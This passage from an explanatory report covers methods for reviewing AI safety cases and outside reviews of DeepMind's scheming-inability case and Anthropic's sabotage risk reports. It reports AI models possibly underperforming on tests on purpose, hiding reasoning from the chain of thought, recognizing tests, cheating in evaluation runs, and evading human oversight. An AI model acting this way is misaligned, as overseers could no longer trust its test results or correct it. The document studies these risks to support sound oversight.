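Barrett and colleagues suggest organizing the search for defeaters in stages. The developer first assembles a team with varied expertise, which attacks its own argument. The team can, for example, run a "pre-mortem", imagining that the safety case has failed and asking what most likely caused the failure. Colleagues who did not work on the case then look for further defeaters, and after them outsiders do the same. After each round of criticism, the developer revises the case or records the doubts it could not resolve.

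The main purpose of using challengers is to reduce bias. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defense lawyer and the challengers to a prosecutor, whose opposite biases largely cancel out. The analogy is helpful but too optimistic, because opposite biases cancel only if they are about equally strong, and the developer usually has more time and staff and knows the system better. A court also has a judge to weigh the two sides. If the developer itself decides whether it has answered a challenge, its own bias still determines the outcome.

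The best-known evidence that the method works comes from the company mentioned earlier, which found about 25 unnoticed problems when it first tried defeaters. Barrett and colleagues cite another case, in which outside reviewers of a missile defense system discovered that it might launch a missile by accident. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

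Both accounts come from participants, and neither includes a comparison group, so perhaps any fresh look at the company's safety cases would have uncovered some of the 25 problems. But the problems were probably not trivial, since the company's earlier safety cases had not identified them and many were hard to fix. The method seems worth using, although this evidence doesn't show how many problems a typical search would find.

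Searching for defeaters does not by itself reduce noise. Two reviewers asked to find any faults they can will probably produce different lists, as Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers did. A checklist would make the lists more alike. Barrett and colleagues' checklist covers circular reasoning and other fallacies, uncertainties about future attackers, interactions with other systems, and the developer's cognitive biases. But reviewers who rely on a checklist too heavily will all miss whatever it leaves out.

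Practitioners also complain that there is no rule for when to stop looking for doubts about a safety case. In failure modes and effects analysis, a common engineering method, a team considers how each component could fail and can stop once it has covered them all. There is no comparable list of possible doubts. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) sets developers a standard, indefeasible confidence, that describes a finished search but gives reviewers no way to recognize one. In practice, a team may stop when new doubts seem minor or when it runs out of time, and a release date can influence both that judgment and the time available.

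Specialists also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence above its original level. Suppose Anna is 80% confident in a claim, thinks of a serious objection, and then learns that the developer has a complete answer to it. Some hold that her confidence should return to 80%, as if she had never thought of the objection, while others hold that it should end up higher because the claim has survived a challenge. Which view is right seems to depend on what her original 20% of doubt included. If it included a general worry about problems of this kind, she now has less reason to doubt the claim, and her confidence should end up above 80%. If the objection was a misunderstanding, the developer's answer should only restore her earlier confidence.

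Some practitioners prefer to delete resolved defeaters from the final document, since readers unfamiliar with the method may take them as admissions of weakness. But the deleted objections would be useful to a reviewer because they show which problems the developer considered, and the reviewer might not agree that the developer solved them.

### Writing a case against the system

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case does not justify using the system. It has its own claims and evidence, and it lets a reviewer combine doubts that the developer could dismiss one at a time.

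In the hacking case, suppose the testers spent only two days trying to draw out the model's abilities, the exercises left out industrial control systems, and users of an earlier model doubled its scores within months of release. The developer might call each a minor limitation. A counter-case would combine them into an argument that the model could soon help a non-expert attack a power grid, and that the tests would have missed this. The developer would then have to answer that argument as a whole.

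The DeepMind review team brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising. Its members tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach taken from Leveson, the critic of safety cases. The team sees this approach as a powerful remedy for confirmation bias. It could also create a bias toward rejection, so the decision-maker should not treat the counter-case as a neutral summary. The approach is unlikely to reduce noise, because different teams will probably build different counter-cases.

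A weak counter-case is not evidence that the system is safe, because a reviewer with little time or access may fail to build a convincing argument against a dangerous system. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a reviewer can reject a safety case without writing a counter-case if a necessary warrant has no support.

### Judging alone before conferring

One practitioner told Diemert and colleagues that a "big open discussion" between several reviewers and the authors was the best way to gain confidence in a case. In a discussion, a reviewer who has found a mistake can tell the others. But reviewers who talk before forming their own opinions can also pass on their errors.

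Suppose that five reviewers estimate the probability that a claim is true, and that their errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is roughly the size of a typical error. Write s for this figure, n for the number of reviewers and r for the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. Then

typical error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

If the reviewers work independently, r is 0 and their average has a typical error of 6.7 points. If an early discussion raises r to 0.5 without reducing the reviewers' individual errors, the typical spread between their answers falls from 15 points to 10.6, but the typical error of their average rises to 11.6 points.

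Discussion can reduce individual errors, so reviewers should confer. They can also keep the benefits of independent judgment by writing down their judgments and reasons before the discussion and retaining those original answers afterward. The DeepMind review team recommends individual assessment followed by group discussion, partly to avoid groupthink.

The team's own experience supports keeping the early notes. Taken together, the members' first impressions already included many of the concerns the team later developed. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more of them. When the team returned to the notes at the end, it also found a few significant points that nobody had followed up. One of these, which might have been lost without the notes, was that the case considered whether the model was able to scheme but not how inclined it was to do so.

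When reviewers form their first judgments independently, the average of those judgments contains less noise. Independence also protects against one source of bias, the influence of a senior or confident colleague, but it cannot remove a bias that the reviewers already share.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Separate reviews have another use. The fish-counting method described earlier can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed.

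Suppose that reviewer A finds 12 flaws and reviewer B finds 10, and that four flaws are on both lists. B therefore found a third of A's flaws. If B also found a third of all the flaws, and that third was 10 flaws, there must be 30 in total:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so an estimated 12 remain.

The calculation assumes that both reviewers read the same version of the case, that every item on their lists is a real flaw, and that they can tell when two comments describe the same one. It also assumes that B is no more likely to find a flaw because A found it. Even if these assumptions hold, the estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the small number of flaws both reviewers found. With three shared flaws it would have been 40, and with five, 24.

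The last assumption is the least realistic. Some flaws are easier to see than others, and reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Here are three situations, with expected numbers rounded in the third:

| Situation | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 flaws, all equally easy to find | 12 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 30 |
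| The same 30, plus 20 that neither reviewer is able to see | 12 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 obvious flaws and 40 subtle ones | 12 | 12 | 7 | 21 | 50 |

In the second situation, the reviewers' lists look the same as in the first, but 32 flaws remain unfound instead of 12. The reviewers cannot tell from their results that the other 20 exist. In the third, each reviewer finds 80% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Most of the overlap between their lists comes from the obvious flaws, so the search looks nearly complete. The estimated number of remaining flaws is about four, but the true number is about 33.

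The estimate can also be too high. If A is an expert in hacking and B in statistics, they may find different flaws because they look for different things. With only one flaw found by both, the estimate would be 120. Dividing the document between the reviewers would also inflate the estimate, so the method works only if both review all of it.

When reviewers have similar backgrounds, a high estimate of missed flaws is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is a poor reason to stop. A third reviewer from another field would be a better check than one who thinks like the first two. The estimate also counts every flaw equally, so a decision-maker cannot tell from it whether the missed flaws are spelling mistakes or fatal errors. It indicates how incomplete the review may be, but does not reduce bias or noise.

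### Delphi and Cooke's method

Averaging separate answers is the simplest way to combine expert judgments. More structured methods are designed to keep the advantages of discussion without its social pressures, or to give more weight to experts with better track records.

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously. An organizer sends everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their own. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Because the answers are anonymous, experts judge a junior engineer's argument the same way they judge a director's.

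In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi and found that Delphi panels were usually more accurate than ordinary meetings and than averages of answers from people who never interacted. But many of the experiments used general-knowledge questions whose answers the organizers could look up, so the findings may not apply to judging whether an AI model would deceive its testers.

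Delphi reliably reduces disagreement, which is not always an improvement. Suppose four experts are 90% confident in a claim and a fifth is only 40% confident because she has noticed an error in the test records. If the organizer reports only the average, 80%, the fifth expert may assume she is missing something and raise her answer. If the organizer also circulates her reason, the other four may lower theirs. The panel could reach the same level of agreement in both cases, whether or not it had accounted for the error.

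Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts' judgments by how well they do on test questions. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers "seed" questions, to which the organizer knows or will soon know the answers. The experts give ranges rather than single figures, such as a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are reasonably narrow and contain the true value about as often as they should. Experts who do badly on the seed questions may get no weight.

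Suppose Anna and Mark each give 90% ranges for 20 seed questions. Anna's ranges contain the true value 18 times, the number expected of 90% ranges. Mark's contain it only ten times. If his ranges deserved 90% confidence, he would do this badly less than once in 100,000 attempts, so he is almost certainly overconfident. An equal average would give their answers to the real questions the same weight, while Cooke's method would give almost all the weight to Anna's.

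Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers are known, directly reduces one kind of bias because it identifies overconfident experts. Cooke and his colleagues have compared performance-weighted averages with equal-weighted ones across many real panels. They found that performance weights usually do better, including on seed questions not used to set the weights. The evidence is encouraging, but much of it comes from the method's developers, and it concerns the seed questions because the real ones often have no known answer.

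For frontier AI, good seed questions are hard to find. An organizer could ask reviewers to forecast how much users will improve a model's test scores in the six months after release, then compare the forecasts with the result. Reviewers who forecast this well may be better at judging the developer's safety margin. Good forecasts would be weaker evidence that they can tell when a model is hiding its abilities, and there may never be enough cases with known answers to test that skill directly.

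### A panel of simulated experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and a second panel may give different answers. Barrett and colleagues therefore ran a Delphi panel entirely on a language model. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and assigned them a total of 40 expert roles, such as economist or futurist. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the previous round, and could revise its answer. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. Copies whose answers had changed less between rounds counted more toward the final figure.

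The panel forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the questions were posted after December 1, 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that events it gave a 70% chance, for instance, came closer to happening 70% of the time. The humans had one advantage, because their final forecasts could use news from months after the model's training data ended.

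But calibration alone is a limited test of forecasting. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but would give no help in telling which events were more likely. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than the human ones, which may explain some of its advantage. The panel was more likely to be wrong when its simulated experts disagreed more, which hints that disagreement could be a useful warning, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.

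Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the hacking template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and evade the training meant to draw out their abilities. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the standard deviation for each answer was four to seven percentage points. They present this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose estimates vary.

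The experts' answers could be consistent and still wrong, because all 50 experts were the same model with the same training. Any mistaken belief it held about scheming could affect every role and every run. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula all 50 would be equivalent to only about two independent experts, and to fewer if the correlation were higher.

Barrett and colleagues could also control how much the answers varied by adjusting the language model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more or less random. They chose a high value to get a range of opinions, and found that at zero the answers were too similar to be useful. A temperature of zero would have made the panel even more reproducible without adding any knowledge about AI. Giving extra weight to copies that rarely changed their answers has a related problem, since a copy may keep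 its answer without knowing more than the others.

Vague questions cause trouble for simulated and human experts alike. One defeater, as summarized, was that serious attacks "may stay undisclosed", and the panel gave it 69%. Some serious attacks almost certainly do stay undisclosed. A reviewer needs to know whether enough do to make the developer's list of attacks misleading, and it is unclear whether the 69% answers that question.

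A simulated panel reduces noise, but its judgments may still be biased. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining it with human experts, who could add recent information and specialist knowledge. They also suggest using language models to search for defeaters. This seems safer because a person can check each proposed defeater and discard the bad ones, though the person would still need to look for flaws the model missed.

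Good forecasting does not show that a model can review a safety case. A more direct test would be to plant known flaws in a realistic case, then count how many the model finds and how many of its objections are mistaken. Human reviewers could take the same test. The planted flaws would have to include subtle ones, such as a route to harm that the case omits, because simpler software can already partly detect circular arguments and undefined terms.

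### Manuals for assessors

Regulators who regularly review safety cases cannot convene an expert panel for each one, so they make their assessors' judgments more consistent by writing down what to look for.

The Safety Assessment Principles of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation set out what inspectors should expect from a nuclear site's safety case, and more detailed guides cover particular technical subjects. Inspectors judge which principles apply and how much evidence to demand, taking into account how serious the hazard is, rather than treating the principles as pass-or-fail rules. The Health and Safety Executive's Safety Report Assessment Manual covers chemical plants and other sites where a major accident is possible. It gives assessors criteria for each part of an operator's report, including the accident analysis and emergency plans.

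Manuals like these mainly address noise. The closest evidence that they work comes from the GRADE experiments in medicine, which also suggest that assessors agree most when a scheme gives them rough cut-offs. If a manual requires assessors to check whether monitoring is "adequate" without giving a cut-off, they may all examine the monitoring but still disagree about whether it is adequate.

A manual can reduce bias if it makes assessors look for evidence they would otherwise ignore, such as reports of near misses. Like any shared scale, it can also spread a bias. Publishing the manual helps, since developers and critics can then see the criteria and object to them.

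New assessors also need practice in applying the criteria. The DeepMind review team suggests that a team new to safety cases start with a small one that another team has already reviewed, then compare findings. This should make the two teams more consistent, but it will make the new team more accurate only if the original review was good. A practice case with known flaws would therefore be better.

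### Recording and deciding dissent

Reviewers may still disagree after following all these procedures, and the organization has to reach a decision anyway. If it publishes only the majority's conclusion, nobody can learn from the dissent later.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for employees who disagree with an established agency position on a matter within its mission. An employee can submit a "differing professional opinion", which is examined by a small panel that includes a member from a list the employee proposes. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision and explains it in writing. The employee can appeal. In a separate process, staff can record their disagreement with a document before the agency finishes it.

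This procedure can reduce bias in the final decision because it lets someone who disagrees with a consensus make the agency re-examine it. It does not reduce noise in the reviewers' judgments, and it should not be used to force them to agree. How well it works depends on whether staff feel able to object and whether the panel and the manager are willing to overturn a colleague's decision.

A record of dissent is more useful if it states what the disagreement is about. Suppose three reviewers vote to approve a model and a fourth, Mark, votes against. "Mark considered the evidence insufficient" could mean that he doubts the facts, wants stronger proof, or thinks the remaining risk is too high. If the reviewers instead record that he believes the model recognized the tests and held back, the developer knows which experiment might resolve the disagreement. If researchers later find that the model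 does recognize tests, the decision-maker can look up every approval that assumed it did not.

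## What have outside reviews of AI safety arguments found?

Outside reviewers have published detailed assessments of safety arguments from two frontier developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One team examined DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was incapable of scheming, and worked almost entirely from the published paper. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments and had access to confidential material.

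### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind published its safety case in 2025, in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The top claim, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind therefore did not have to prove the harder claim that the model had the goals its developers intended.

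The argument depends on two capabilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how its developers use it, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. In simplified form, DeepMind argued:

severe harm → (top human-level stealth AND basic situational awareness)

(NOT top human-level stealth) OR (NOT basic situational awareness)

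therefore, no severe harm

The logic is valid. A burglar who needs both a key and an alarm code can't get in if he lacks either one.

DeepMind supported the first premise mainly by comparing AI models with employees. It said that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cited two earlier papers as expert consensus that a model would also need situational awareness. DeepMind based the second premise on Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. It expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months.

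The reviewers thought the argument was clear and the tests thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. DeepMind had been unusually open about its doubts. The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters and labeled ten of them as already noted by DeepMind. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that models work faster than people, that commercial pressure might weaken oversight, that the tests might be too narrow, and that the model might have underperformed on purpose.

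DeepMind considered these doubts important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. Both sides therefore already knew about half of the doubts on the list, but disagreed about whether DeepMind could proceed without resolving them.

### What the reviewers objected to

DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the six reviewers began, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had to work out most of the rest themselves. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the whole system of tools, memory and human supervisors around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The top claim was broader than the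 argument because it covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the paper discussed only harm from scheming.

The reviewers then gave counter-examples to the first premise. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone had the access to make a damaging change and didn't need exceptional stealth, because the usual checks failed to stop it.

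The reviewers also read the papers DeepMind had cited. Those papers supported the view that situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but did not establish how much of it a model would need to cause severe harm. One of the two papers cited as evidence of expert consensus also discusses alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind needed to show only that one capability was missing, and they recommended requiring it to show that both were. If the first premise is true, lacking either capability is enough, but the reviewers doubted that premise. They thought a model's surroundings might supply some of what it lacked, for example if its instructions contained information it could not have worked out alone. Showing that both capabilities are missing would give some protection against being wrong about which one matters.

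The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the 11 for situational awareness, because nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete a task. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it.

Their verdicts were more favorable to what DeepMind said about the test results than to what it inferred from them:

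| Claim | How well the evidence confirms it |
| --- | --- |
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires. | Moderately |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests. | Moderately |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth. | Weakly |
| The model fails the situational awareness tests. | Moderately |
| A model that fails these tests lacks basic situational awareness. | Weakly |
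| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness. | Weakly |

A model might fail a situational awareness test because it gives up too early or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Most of the tests also ran in a single session, but a model in actual use might learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

### The three counter-cases

The reviewers developed their main doubts into three counter-cases, none of which tried to show that the model would cause harm.

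The first objection was to DeepMind's reliance on tests. It had six parts, and the reviewers thought any one of them could be enough to undermine the claim. DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance, the situational awareness tests were too similar to one another, and the stealth tests were weaker than they looked. Black-box tests also cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical industries require. They show what a model did, which may differ from what it understood or could have done. Finally, DeepMind never explained why behavioral tests alone should suffice, when other industries combine them with design analysis, operating experience and other evidence.

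DeepMind used low scores to argue that the model lacked situational awareness. This reasoning is circular, because a model that had situational awareness might score low on purpose.

The second counter-case was about human oversight. DeepMind assumed that its oversight of AI models would work at least as well as oversight of employees, but did not say who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how quickly. The reviewers argued that models can produce more output than people can check, and that many copies of one model may share the same fault. People who check AI output also get tired and come to trust the system too much. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

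The third was about the organization and processes behind the product. A developer may test one version of a model and release another, use faulty testing software, weaken its safeguards under commercial pressure, or employ people who lack the necessary skills. Good test scores don't rule out any of these problems. The aviation, nuclear power and medical device industries all require evidence about the organization as well as the product.

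### Where the reviewers' own judgment entered

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case. In another paper it had described such harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers drew on a New York AI law and British government guidance, and settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

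The reviewers' counter-examples depend on how severe harm is defined. The CrowdStrike outage meets their definition but may not meet DeepMind's description, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so while they show that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, which is relevant to DeepMind's broad top claim, they are weaker evidence about whether that oversight would stop deliberate sabotage. The reviewers also briefly mention Société Générale, a French bank where a trader hid bets that lost it billions of euros. That case may be the most relevant, because the trader was deceiving his employer.

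The verdicts in the table are also matters of judgment. The reviewers considered likelihood ratios but decided the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too interdependent. They instead used a five-step verbal scale, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". This avoids false precision, but people still have to decide what counts as moderate. For example, the claim that the model fails the situational awareness tests is close to a plain description of the results, so another reviewer might have said the evidence strongly confirmed it. The two members who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they said its outputs were "not directly useful".

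The reviewers' most consequential judgment was which standard to apply. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the paper, but DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers came up with 14 possible purposes, including supporting a deployment decision, setting norms for the field and heading off regulation. They then applied the standards for a deployment decision. The lack of risk targets or a systematic list of hazards is a serious failing by those standards, but it would be normal in a research paper about new tests.

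Some of the criticisms would also apply to almost any current AI safety case. In the first counter-case, the reviewers mention failure rates of around one in a billion, which no set of behavioral tests could establish. They accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

One of the paper's authors, Robin Bloomfield, is a co-creator of Assurance 2.0, the method the team used. The team credits the method with helping it find important problems, but the paper is weak evidence for that because many of those problems were already in the team's first impressions. The reviewers had studied the method by then, so it may still have helped. Some objections concern departures from the guidance for a related notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, and might not trouble a reviewer trained in another method. These concerns don't undermine the more concrete criticisms.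 For example, anyone who reads DeepMind's tests can check whether nine of them are nearly the same.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described the report as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy and concluded that the risk was very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic published an internal review and METR's review alongside the report.

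Anthropic's argument covered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR had far more access than DeepMind's reviewers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from its tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it knew of no reason the test results would be misleading. The process took just over two months.

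For each claim, METR rated whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. Readers can therefore see when METR accepted a claim but thought poorly of the argument for it. METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with what Anthropic said about all nine routes, but only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have dangerous goals.

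METR's main objection concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Anthropic had found little sign of deceptive motives there. METR replied that a model might have bad motives without writing about them, especially if its training had discouraged it from doing so. METR also thought the model might recognize a test without any written reasoning. It accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

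The review also led Anthropic to correct a claim about its own model. The company first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic already had the information to check this, but investigated only after METR asked for details. It found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. The correction weakened one of Anthropic's main sources of evidence.

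METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It planned to interview employees to see whether their accounts matched the company's answers, but managed to interview only one. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring but not strong evidence.

### Agreement with weaker support

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received it on February 11, 2026, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though with more reservations. It fully agreed with Anthropic about five of the eight routes to catastrophe and "mostly" agreed about the other three.

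METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) set out two major disagreements. One was that Anthropic had tested the model's behavior largely in artificial scenarios without studying in depth how often the model recognized them as artificial. METR also listed examples of misbehavior, including cheating. While measuring the models' capabilities, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR called the examples weak evidence that some misaligned goals were present, but did not consider them strong signs that the model was pursuing a coherent misaligned goal. Because Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the misbehavior, METR thought it might have missed other kinds too.

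METR therefore rated itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. It could still accept the conclusion because the argument had other support, including the claim that the model's limited abilities would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under monitoring.

METR's other major disagreement was about the evidence for that kind of limit. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't think would reliably detect dangerous new abilities. METR (2026) said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

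Anthropic told METR privately that one of its own experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at secretly completing suspicious tasks than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the same report had undetected problems.

In May 2026 METR published a review of another Anthropic argument about the same model. Anthropic claimed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. It reasoned that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other dangerous fields. Most of the company's tests of this ability had already become too easy for the model, so Anthropic again relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

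METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with a survey about Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most skeptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each saw a 45% chance would give the same result as fifteen who each saw a 1% chance, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low.

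Three employees first said that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five about their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in conversation, although the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure in this case. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and said that Anthropic had miscounted the missing response as a negative one (METR, 2026).

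The argument also had a gap, because a model could speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it. For instance, it could run every experiment while people only chose the direction. The threat Anthropic described would then be real even though the company's claim about full automation was true.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field after months of public use.

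The lack of outside reports is stronger evidence that Opus 4.6 has not automated a scientific field than that it has not sabotaged anything. People would probably have noticed the automation, but a model attempting sabotage would try to avoid incidents that people could trace to it.

METR's grading scheme can also make the faults look milder than they are. It calls a fault "critical" only if the fault makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. None of its reviews of Anthropic found a critical fault. But METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information about automated research, and graded some faults as critical if the answers had not reassured it. So the same fault can get a different grade depending on what the reviewer knows from elsewhere. A regulator that required the developer's own argument to prove safety could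 have rejected the argument on the same findings.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic revised, or was expected to revise, each report in response to METR. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had also agreed to publish more about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models.

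In March 2026 Anthropic sent METR a revised sabotage report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In the second version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Both of METR's major disagreements remained, and it was still uncertain whether the model could hide such goals. METR expected Anthropic to correct how the report on automated research described the survey.

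METR withdrew or downgraded some objections because of information that Anthropic gave it privately and did not add to the public report. Readers can see that METR changed its mind, but they can't check whether its reasons were good.

Most of the documented revisions changed Anthropic's text, while some of METR's requests for better evidence went unmet. In 2025 METR warned that the model might recognize tests, and that future reports would need better ways to show what more capable models could not do. Both problems became major points of disagreement in 2026. They had mattered less for Opus 4 because its limited abilities were themselves reassuring. As models improve, developers lose that reassurance and have to rely more on the evidence that METR found weak.

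Outside review has also become a more regular part of Anthropic's process. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic said it would give some external reviewers the unredacted text and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic wrote that report under its revised safety policy, while the 2025 report was a practice run. The review of DeepMind's case records no resulting change to the case or to Gemini.

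### What outsiders found, and what they could not settle

The reviews reached different verdicts partly because they asked different questions.

| Review | Main material | Was the developer's conclusion right? | Did the developer's argument support it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Lessons from External Review*, April 2026 | The published case | Did not say | No |
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, one interview | Yes | Mostly |
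| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Yes | In part, with two major disagreements |
| METR, May 2026 | Published section, confidential supplement | Yes, given outside evidence | No |

METR asked whether the risk was low, using whatever evidence it had. DeepMind's reviewers asked whether the document justified its claim. They never said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and someone could accept all their criticisms and still think it was harmless. In the spring of 2026, both asked whether the developer's own argument was good enough, and they gave the same answer about two different companies.

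Outside reviewers succeeded most clearly when they found specific, checkable errors: a mistaken statement about training, a miscounted survey response, nine similar tests presented as separate ones, and a top claim broader than its argument. The developers could have found these errors themselves, and probably would have wanted to. METR needed access to the company to find the first two. DeepMind's reviewers found the other two in a published paper, so outsiders can do useful work without such access if the developer publishes its argument in enough detail.

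It is harder to say how much the outsiders added to internal review. Anthropic's own reviewers also examined the 2025 report, but METR saw a draft of their review while doing its own. The two lists of problems were therefore not independent, so comparing them is not a good way to estimate how many problems both reviews missed. Anthropic also had the power to veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews. Its only edit to the reviews that appeared was to make METR rephrase one minor point.

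None of the reviewers could tell whether a model had behaved well because it was safe or because it recognized the test. DeepMind's reviewers and METR raised this doubt independently about models from different companies. Reading Anthropic's confidential documents did not resolve it for METR, because nobody at Anthropic knew the answer either.

The reviewers also could not make "very low" precise. METR's 2025 review calls the sabotage risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the main text, with no sign that the terms meant different things. The distinction matters because Anthropic later raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second general risk report. Without a number or a definition, readers cannot tell how large that increase is, or whether METR's earlier agreement would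 still apply.

People outside these arrangements have only the public text. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) compared the scores that Anthropic published in August for several models, but could only guess why the company had not released one of them. METR has begun to make its own risk assessments as well as reviewing developers' assessments. Its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This approach gives the assessor more control over which risks to consider, while a reviewer who starts from a developer's document may never look at a problem it leaves out.

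A thorough review may still cover only part of a report. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, but not its sections on chemical and biological weapons. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in the company's classifiers against chemical and biological threats.

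## Does an independent assessor judge better?

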